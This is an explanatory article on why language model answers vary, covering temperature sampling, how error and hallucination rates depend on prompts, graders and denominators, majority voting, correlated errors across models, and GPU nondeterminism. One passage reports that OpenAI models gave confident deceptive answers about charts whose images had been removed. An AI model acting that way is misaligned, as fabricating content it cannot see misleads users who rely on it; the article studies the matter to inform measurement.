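# Randomness in language model outputs and whether measured error rates transfer across prompts

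## How a language model produces an answer and what an error rate measures

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. In chat products such as ChatGPT, the user writes a prompt and the model's continuation is the answer. The model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and it answers some prompts incorrectly nearly every time. Developers summarise these mistakes as a percentage, called an error rate or hallucination rate, which depends on the prompts tested as well as the model. Whether the rate holds for someone else's questions depends on what is random in an answer and what the rate averages over.

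### From tokens to answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words and otherwise pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which spreads or sharpens the probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end.

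Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and, at temperature 1, the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.70, "Sydney" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.05 (the figures are invented). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these probabilities to about 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. Raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, although in practice answers can still vary a little because of the hardware and software. Lowering the temperature does not necessarily reduce errors. If "Sydney" were the most likely token, a lower temperature would make the wrong answer more frequent, and at zero the program would give it almost every time.

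A full answer y is a string of such draws, and its probability is the product of the steps:

p(y given x) = p(y₁ given x) × p(y₂ given x, y₁) × p(y₃ given x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prompt x therefore fixes a probability distribution over answers rather than a single answer, and the user sees one draw from it. The product also shows that the tokens are not drawn independently. Once "Sydney" is in the text, every later token depends on it, and a paragraph about the capital's harbour may follow.

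Current models add steps between prompt and answer. The reasoning models described in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model GPT-5.2, produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. They sample the tokens in that chain too, and a search tool may add web pages that change from day to day. The notation p(y given x) still applies if it covers everything that happens between the prompt and the final answer.

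### The error rate as an average

A grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as an error. The per-prompt error probability q(x) is the chance that the grader rejects one sampled answer to prompt x. It equals the sum of p(y given x) over every answer y that the grader would reject. In the Canberra example, q(x) is 0.30 at temperature 1, about 0.12 at temperature 0.5, and 0 at temperature 0.

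Users send many different prompts, some far more often than others. A prompt distribution is such a mix of prompts with their frequencies, and the error rate is the average of q(x) over it:

R = E[q(x)] = Σₓ P(x) q(x)

where P(x) is the share of prompt x in the mix. In practice a tester usually collects some prompts, samples one answer to each, and reports the fraction that the grader rejects. If the prompts are a random draw from the mix, that fraction is an unbiased estimate of R.

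The error rate R does not show how errors are spread over the prompts. An R of 10% can come from a model with q(x) = 0.1 on every prompt, or from one that is always wrong on a tenth of the prompts and always right on the rest. In the first case, a second run will usually give the right answer, and a disagreement between two runs is a warning. In the second, the errors persist when the prompt is run again. A tester has to sample several answers per prompt to tell these cases apart. For its capability tests, OpenAI likewise distinguishes randomness over repeated attempts at one problem from variation in difficulty between problems.

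The error rate R depends on the model, the prompt distribution, the grader, and the decoding setting, so a model has no single error rate. The decoding setting includes the temperature and, for current systems, the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed. OpenAI's publications show how much R changes with each factor.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to ChatGPT queries contained errors when the model could search the web, and 12.0% when it could not. These runs used the maximum reasoning effort, which many users never select.

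The choice of prompts matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for gpt-5-thinking, an earlier reasoning model, on several sets of prompts. With browsing, the model got 4.5% of its factual claims wrong on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card). On LongFact and FActScore, two public benchmarks that ask for detailed accounts of concepts, objects and notable people, the rate was 0.7% to 1.0% with browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*) and 1.1% to 3.7% without it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). Anyone who had seen only the benchmark rates with browsing would have expected less than a quarter of the production error rate, though the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI describes a different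 grading procedure for each.

OpenAI has since moved to a third kind of prompt, conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations are likely to be much higher than in ordinary use. It also reports how often the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged, which is closer to a measure of persistent error than any overall rate.

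A reported error rate can change even when the names of the model and the test stay the same. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was first listed as 4.2%, changed to 2% a few hours later, and then returned to 4.2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which comes from the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run. Noise of that size is as large as a 4% error rate itself. Two Stanford researchers quoted by Forlini noted that the system card does not even give the number of test items. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, states that its scores are the maximum at any reasoning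 effort and that the research environment may produce slightly different output from the public ChatGPT.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An answer can also fail for other reasons, such as omitting a step or ignoring an instruction. A hallucination rate is therefore an error rate measured with a grader that rejects an answer only if it contains a hallucination.

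To check whether a statement is false, a grader needs a source of truth about the world. To check whether it is unsupported, the grader needs only the text that the user supplied, such as a contract to be summarised. A statement can pass the first check and fail the second. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a document that wrongly states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where they took place according to the document and answers Paris, the answer is true of the world but unsupported by the text.

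Bang and colleagues call that an intrinsic hallucination, a conflict with the input. Their other category, extrinsic hallucination, is a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. They treat factual error separately because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when uncertain hallucinates less but is no better informed. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, the answer is out of date and so false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. This definition is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders can seldom inspect their training data. HalluLens works around this with questions about invented things and questions built from Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume most models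 have trained on. OpenAI's grader checks claims against the web, so it would presumably mark the Tokyo answer as an error. That convention is more useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on an answer, but because the conventions differ, two "hallucination rates" may count different events.

The boundary between hallucination and other failures is also loose. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, and checked whether models answered anyway. The GPT-5 card reports that OpenAI's older model o3 gave a deceptive response in 87% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 9%. A confident description of a missing chart is an unsupported statement, but the card classifies these results as deception and leaves them out of its hallucination rates.

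### Per question, per claim, per response

An error rate also depends on whether the errors are divided by all the questions or only by those the model answered. The two rates can differ on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, because a model may decline to answer. The GPT-5 system card reports that gpt-5-thinking without web access answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and left 5% unanswered. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left 52% unanswered.

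| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 40% | 26% |
| questions attempted | 42% | 54% |
| questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |

With identical answers, the small model looks better in the top row, worse in the middle row, and much better in the last. The testing firm Artificial Analysis used the last row's denominator when it published a hallucination rate of about 86% for GPT-5.5. As the Substack writer karozieminski points out, this does not mean that 86% of all answers were wrong. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, and the 86% applies only to the remaining 43%, so wrong answers made up about 37% of the total.

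A long response can contain many factual claims, so errors can be counted per claim or per response. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI measured both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major factual error. Aigazine, a news site, gives the results as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

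A simple model links them. If a response contains n claims, and each is wrong with probability 0.008 independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.058 gives n = ln(0.942) / ln(0.992) ≈ 7.4. About seven independent claims per response would account for both figures.

But claims in one response are not independent. They share a prompt, which may be easy or hard, and each statement affects the ones after it. A model that names the wrong person as head of a company may go on to give that person's birthplace and career. A given number of wrong claims is therefore concentrated in fewer responses, so the same two percentages imply more claims per response. If each bad response contained three wrong claims on average, the figures would imply about 22 claims per response. Seven is close to the minimum, which applies when every bad response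 contains exactly one wrong claim. The severity rule also raises the estimate, because a response with only minor errors adds to the count of wrong claims but not to the count of bad responses.

OpenAI's August figures for gpt-5-thinking provide a check on whether errors occur independently across claims. Responses contained 7.2 correct claims on average, and 4.5% of claims were wrong, which implies about 7.5 claims per response. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses would contain at least one, but 4.8% contained a major error. The gap arises partly because errors cluster in the same responses and partly because the 4.8% excludes minor errors. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

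Four months later, the same model served as a baseline for GPT-5.2, and Aigazine gives its error rates in that test as 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. The rate per claim had fallen to a quarter of the August value, while the rate per response had risen by half. OpenAI describes both tests in nearly the same words, as production-like prompts with a grading model that has web access, and does not explain the change in the later card's hallucination section. The cause could be a difference in the prompts, the grader, the way it splits a response into claims, or the version of the model. A reader who compared the August rate of 4.5% of claims with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would infer a more than fivefold improvement, but the December comparison supports a reduction of about a quarter.

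Comparisons within a single test can also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. On prompts that users had flagged for errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it tends to make more claims per response. The improvement therefore helps someone who looks up a single date much more than someone who forwards the whole answer to a client.

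## How random answers differ from noise added to a fixed function

People who take measurements usually treat random error as noise added to a fixed true value, and they reduce it by repeating the measurement. Whether the same method works for a language model, whose errors also vary from run to run, depends on where the randomness enters, as a comparison with a thermometer and an ordinary computer program shows.

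### A thermometer, a program and a language model

A thermometer in a bath whose true temperature is f(x) shows

reading = f(x) + e

where e is a random error with mean zero and a known spread, say a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The true temperature does not change between readings. All the randomness is in e, which behaves the same way in a cold bath as in a warm one.

An ordinary program has no e. It always returns the same output for the same input, so a bug makes it fail every time on certain inputs, and q(x) is either 0 or 1. The program still has a failure rate, but only the choice of inputs is random. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs on a million random inputs each and counted an average of 387 failures per program, a rate of about 0.04%. A user whose work involved only the inputs that one program fails on would see it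 fail every time.

With a language model, both the choice of prompt and the answer are random. Its q(x) can take any value from 0 to 1, and the prompt determines the whole distribution of answers. The prompt about Australia's capital produced three cities, each with some probability. A prompt about the date of a treaty produces different candidates with different probabilities, and the two prompts share no error term e. At temperature zero the model behaves much like the program, and *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that it can still be confidently wrong when every source of variation is controlled.

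| | Thermometer | Program with bugs | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies when the input stays the same | the error e | nothing | the whole answer |
| Chance of an error on input x | the same for every x | 0 or 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| What repetition reveals | the true value, ever more closely | nothing new | the distribution of answers to that prompt |

### Which assumptions about noise fail

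Instrument noise is easy to handle because it has zero mean and a stable spread, it does not depend on the input, and similar inputs give similar outputs.

Because the noise has a mean of zero, readings scatter around the true value and their average approaches it. Answers such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" can't be averaged, so the closest equivalent for a language model is that its most common answer is correct. That answer is often wrong, because training rewards likely text and for some questions the likeliest text is a mistake. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The most common answer was correct on only 45% of the problems.

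The spread also changes from prompt to prompt. If a grader marks each answer right or wrong, the variance of one result is q(x)(1 − q(x)). This is zero for a prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest when q(x) is 0.5. A tester therefore cannot measure the spread on one prompt and apply it to the next. A small spread also does not show that the model is usually right, since q(x) = 0.01 and q(x) = 0.99 give the same variance.

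As with noise added to a fixed function, repeated answers to one prompt are independent of each other, because each run starts afresh. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems and found that a problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. So q(x) is a stable quantity that a tester can measure, provided the model and its settings stay fixed. But unlike such noise, the errors depend on the input. The developer of a language model would need to publish a separate error figure for every prompt, whereas a thermometer's maker can publish one for the whole scale.

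Finally, a thermometer that reads correctly at 20 °C and 30 °C will almost certainly read correctly at 25 °C, because its response is smooth. The same inference is unsafe for a language model because, as *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* notes, small changes in phrasing or context can produce large changes in its behaviour. Software testing is a better guide to this problem than measurement theory, because one changed digit can likewise send an ordinary program down a faulty branch. Software testers have therefore never been able to interpolate between test cases, and some instead draw test inputs in the proportions that users will send them, known as the operational profile.

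### A hundred readings and a hundred answers

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 readings with the thermometer. The standard error of their average is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05 °C, a tenth of the error of a single reading. With 10,000 readings, it would be 0.005 °C.

Now suppose a tester asks a language model the same question 100 times, and q(x) = 0.7. About 70 answers will be wrong, and the standard error of the estimated q(x) is

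√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

Here too, the standard error falls as one over the square root of the number of runs, but the runs estimate the model's chance of answering wrongly. The hundred runs only confirm that this chance is 0.7, and the next answer is still just as likely to be wrong.

A user could combine the runs by taking the most common answer. This is called majority voting or self-consistency, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. Its success depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, which can differ between prompts with the same q(x). With 100 runs that each have a 30% chance of being correct, the wrong runs might all give the same answer. That answer then gets about 70 votes, and the correct answer wins less than once in 100,000 attempts. If the wrong runs instead spread evenly over seven answers, each gets about 10 votes, and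 the correct answer wins more than 99% of the time.

With an unlimited number of runs, the vote always returns the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick call the share of problems on which that answer is correct the modal ceiling. In their data from the small Llama model, a single answer was correct about 27% of the time and the vote 45% of the time. The model was right in more than half of its runs on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where voting improved accuracy because the errors were scattered, which let the correct answer win without a majority. The vote had mostly settled by 64 runs.

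On harder questions, the wrong answers can agree. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes voting as backfiring on a science problem when a vote over 64 runs has lower expected accuracy than a single run. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that this happened on 56.6% of problems for one model and 65.7% for another. Voting can still help on the remaining problems, so average accuracy over the test may rise or fall. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used runs collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

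Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers more likely to coincide. The open-weight model Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, so the comparison used the same weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem on five tests, from two sizes of the model, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a problem are the same. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a mathematics test and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% averaged over the ten comparisons. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on the mathematics test a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

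### What a second run reveals

Of the two models with an error rate of 10%, model A has q(x) = 0.1 on every prompt, and model B has q(x) = 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Running every prompt twice gives quite different results for the two models.

| Expected results on 1,000 prompts, two runs each | Model A | Model B | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both runs right | 810 | 900 | 855 |
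| one right, one wrong | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| both runs wrong | 10 | 100 | 55 |

Suppose a user has no answer key. If two runs of model A agree, the chance that the shared answer is wrong is at most 10 in 820, or 1.2%. Two runs of model B always agree, so agreement gives no information about whether the answer is right, and the chance of error stays at 10%. A best-of-three vote would cut model A's error rate to 2.8% or less but leave model B's unchanged.

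Bay and Yearick use a single number for this property, the correlation between the results of two runs on the same prompt. In the notation used here it is

ρ = Var(q(x)) / [R(1 − R)]

where R is the error rate and the variance is taken over prompts. For model A, q(x) never varies, so ρ = 0. For model B the variance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 and R(1 − R) is also 0.09, so ρ = 1. Actual models fall between the two. On logs with 10,000 answers per problem, Bay and Yearick found values from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on two mathematics tests. The last column of the table shows a model with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.5. After one wrong answer, the chance that a second run is also wrong is 55%, against 10% for model A and 100% for model B.

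Model A's error rate is 10% on any mix of prompts, but Model B's could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how many of its bad prompts the mix contains. Real models resemble B a good deal, and the more a model resembles B, the less reliably its error rate on one set of prompts predicts its error rate on another.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Statisticians divide an instrument's squared error into bias, which remains after averaging, and variance, which averaging removes. Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied the same division to language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They write

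Error = Bias² + Variance

for each question, and call the variance's share of the total error-incoherence. A share of 0 means that every error is consistent, and a share of 1 that every error is inconsistent.

Their main measure compares probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also tried a squared-error version, which gave similar results and is easier to work through. If there are only two possible answers and the model picks one per run, the total error is 2q, the squared bias is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q), where q is short for q(x). The variance share is therefore 1 − q. It is 90% for model A and zero for model B, although their error rates are equal. For the question with q(x) = 0.7, it is 30% if all the wrong runs give the same answer and 60% if they spread evenly over seven answers.

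Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU, they put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each set three times. The measured variance therefore includes some effect of the prompt's wording as well as run-to-run variation.

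The variance share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions draw longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared samples of above-median and below-median length within each question. The longer samples were clearly less consistent but about as accurate. In Anthropic's summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues call the link with length their most robust finding. Model size had no uniform effect. Among Qwen3 models on MMLU, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and either flat or slightly reversed.

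The closest parallel to averaging repeated thermometer readings is an experiment with o4-mini. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as it does for instrument readings, but the bias did not change.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide, because the two studies made different comparisons. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared long with short reasoning when it was already on. When they raised the reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, which fits Althoubi's result. The studies also used different measures, since Althoubi looked only at the wrong answers.

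Critics objected mainly to the study's conclusions about future AI. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent but hardly ever fails. The post also reads the results on model size as mixed at best. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism and suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency", which describes the quantity better. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can, so the pattern may come mostly from the questions. That weakens claims about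 the cause but matters less to a tester, who needs to know only that errors after long reasoning are more likely to change on a second run.

### Fowler's comparison with engineering tolerances

Most software developers who now build products on these models learned their trade on machines that give the same output for the same input. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Martin Fowler (2025) suggests that they learn from other kinds of engineers. Structural engineers build in tolerances for factors they cannot measure, and process engineers allow for workers who are sometimes careless. In The Pragmatic Engineer's interview *How AI will change software engineering*, Fowler adds that structural engineers mostly know the properties of wood, concrete and steel but still design for the worst case. He asks what the corresponding tolerances are for language models, and expects some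 "bridges collapsing", particularly in security, because people leave too little margin.

The warning is sound, but setting a tolerance requires knowing the distribution of the variation, not just that variation exists. Suppose tests on a grade of concrete give a mean strength of 40 units and a standard deviation of 4 (the figures are invented). If strengths follow a normal distribution, 95% of samples will exceed 40 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 33.4, and the engineer can design for 33.4 with a further margin on top. This works because the next delivery comes from the same distribution as the test samples, and because extra material makes the structure stronger by a predictable amount.

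The distribution of a language model's answers to a new prompt is unknown until someone samples it, and sampling alone does not show which answers are right. There is also no equivalent of the extra concrete an engineer can add as a safety margin. If a model names the wrong court in a legal brief, no margin around the name makes it safe to use. Fowler recommends asking for any numerical answer at least three times to get a sense of the variation. This exposes unstable answers, but if the model gives the same wrong figure every time, the three runs show no variation.

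The comparison holds best for narrow, repetitive work. A company that uses one fixed prompt to extract totals from invoices can check a random sample of the results, measure the error rate, and plan for it with some margin. The measured rate remains useful as long as the company processes the same kind of invoice. For a general assistant that receives whatever its users type, the only safe assumption about the worst case is q(x) = 1, so the designer has to limit the damage a wrong answer can do.

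### Checks, redundancy and shared errors

The essay *But LLMs are not deterministic!* replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Programmers already manage a good deal of unpredictable behaviour in modern computers, such as the order in which parallel tasks run. The essay recommends clear specifications, tests and feedback loops for language models too, especially in programming, where a developer can run the generated code to see whether it works.

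The computing examples are easier cases because programmers make sure the final result is the same whichever task runs first, whereas a language model's result itself varies. The general point still holds, especially for checks. If a check catches 90% of wrong answers and passes every correct one, an error rate of 10% falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1% of the answers that pass. This works whether the errors are random or persistent, as long as the check catches them. In Bay and Yearick's data from the small Llama model, at least one of the 256 answers was correct on 88% of the problems. A perfect checker would therefore have reached 88%, compared with 45% for voting, but most questions have no such checker.

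Redundancy is weaker because it depends on the copies failing independently. If three systems each fail independently on 10% of inputs, two or more fail together on 2.8%. If they all fail on the same inputs, that figure is 10%, and adding more copies doesn't lower it.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers write the same program without working together, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using different models, tools and programming languages. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had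 read. Taking a vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures, but the average would have been below one if the programs had failed independently.

Different language models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent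 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

Shared errors limit a group of models in two ways. On some questions, no model has the right answer. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it is more than double what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On other questions, one model is right but the rest outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong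 option 87% of the time.

The same problem can make a check unreliable when a language model does the checking. Kim and colleagues used language models instead of the answer key to grade answers. They found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Searching the court's own records or running the code in a test does not depend on the model's misconceptions.

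## Why answers vary when random sampling is switched off

At temperature zero a model always picks the most likely token, but on most servers the same prompt can still produce different text. The computed probabilities vary slightly between runs, and occasionally this changes which token is most likely.

### How other users' traffic changes an answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds to 1000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

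Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is about 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds either small number to 1 first.

Rounding would not make results vary if the numbers were always added in the same order. Yuan and colleagues say the order changes because a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions in parallel, and the order depends on which finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects this explanation. The company's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. They argue that kernels, the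 low-level GPU routines a model uses to produce an answer, add in a fixed order as long as the input has the same shape, but the shape keeps changing on a busy server.

A server collects requests from different users and processes them together as a batch, which is much faster than processing them one by one. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and add up the subtotals. A sum of 1,000 terms might be computed as a single running total in a large batch and as four subtotals of 250 terms each in a small one, with different rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't see or control the other requests.

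The rounding affects the text only where two tokens are almost tied. In a case from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run therefore produced "know" and the second produced "have", and every later token depended on that choice.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again in batches that varied with the load, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. In most answers, the next difference followed almost immediately.

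### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, where the answers gave his place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the distinct texts, so at least 72 of the 80 said "Queens, New York" and diverged later, where two tokens were almost equally likely.

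Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true and a grader would accept either. Counting distinct texts is therefore a poor way to estimate the number of errors.

The engineers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests share the batch. In one step, for example, the new kernel splits a sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so a sum of 1,000 terms always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

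### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use some of the optimizations for particular batch sizes. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its standard settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

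When one request requires a repeatable answer, SGLang slows down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues had it process 11 requests at once, and its output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415 when just one of them had this requirement. Their own system generates all text at full speed and recomputes it in blocks of fixed size only for requests that need repeatable answers. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token.

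More recent systems have reduced the slowdown much further. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model with batch-invariant kernels throughout and "minimal performance overhead". In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept many of the fast kernels but stopped the server from choosing among them according to the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, whereas the deterministic modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Repeatable output is still not the default. vLLM's guide, *Batch Invariance*, describes it as a beta feature that the operator has to switch on.

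Besides batch size, the number and type of GPUs can also change a model's answers. A model split over a different number of GPUs may add numbers in a different order, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses with special kernels. Different types of GPU do some of the arithmetic differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels give repeatable answers on one type of GPU but not necessarily the same answers on another.

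Caching can also make answers vary. To save time, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with one request at a time to rule out batching. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. With caching on, a 7-billion-parameter model took a different course on 37% of multi-step tasks, and on 82% when its weights were compressed to about four bits each.

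### How much the accuracy changes

Two answers can differ in their text and still get the same score. To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on five tests at temperature zero. They used 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations for two mathematics tests, in BF16 and in the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

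| Standard deviation, percentage points | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The top left figure is the "9% variation" in the abstract of the paper, which the NeurIPS conference published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It owes a lot to the size of the test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. If a model had an independent 50% chance on each problem, the standard deviation would be

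√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

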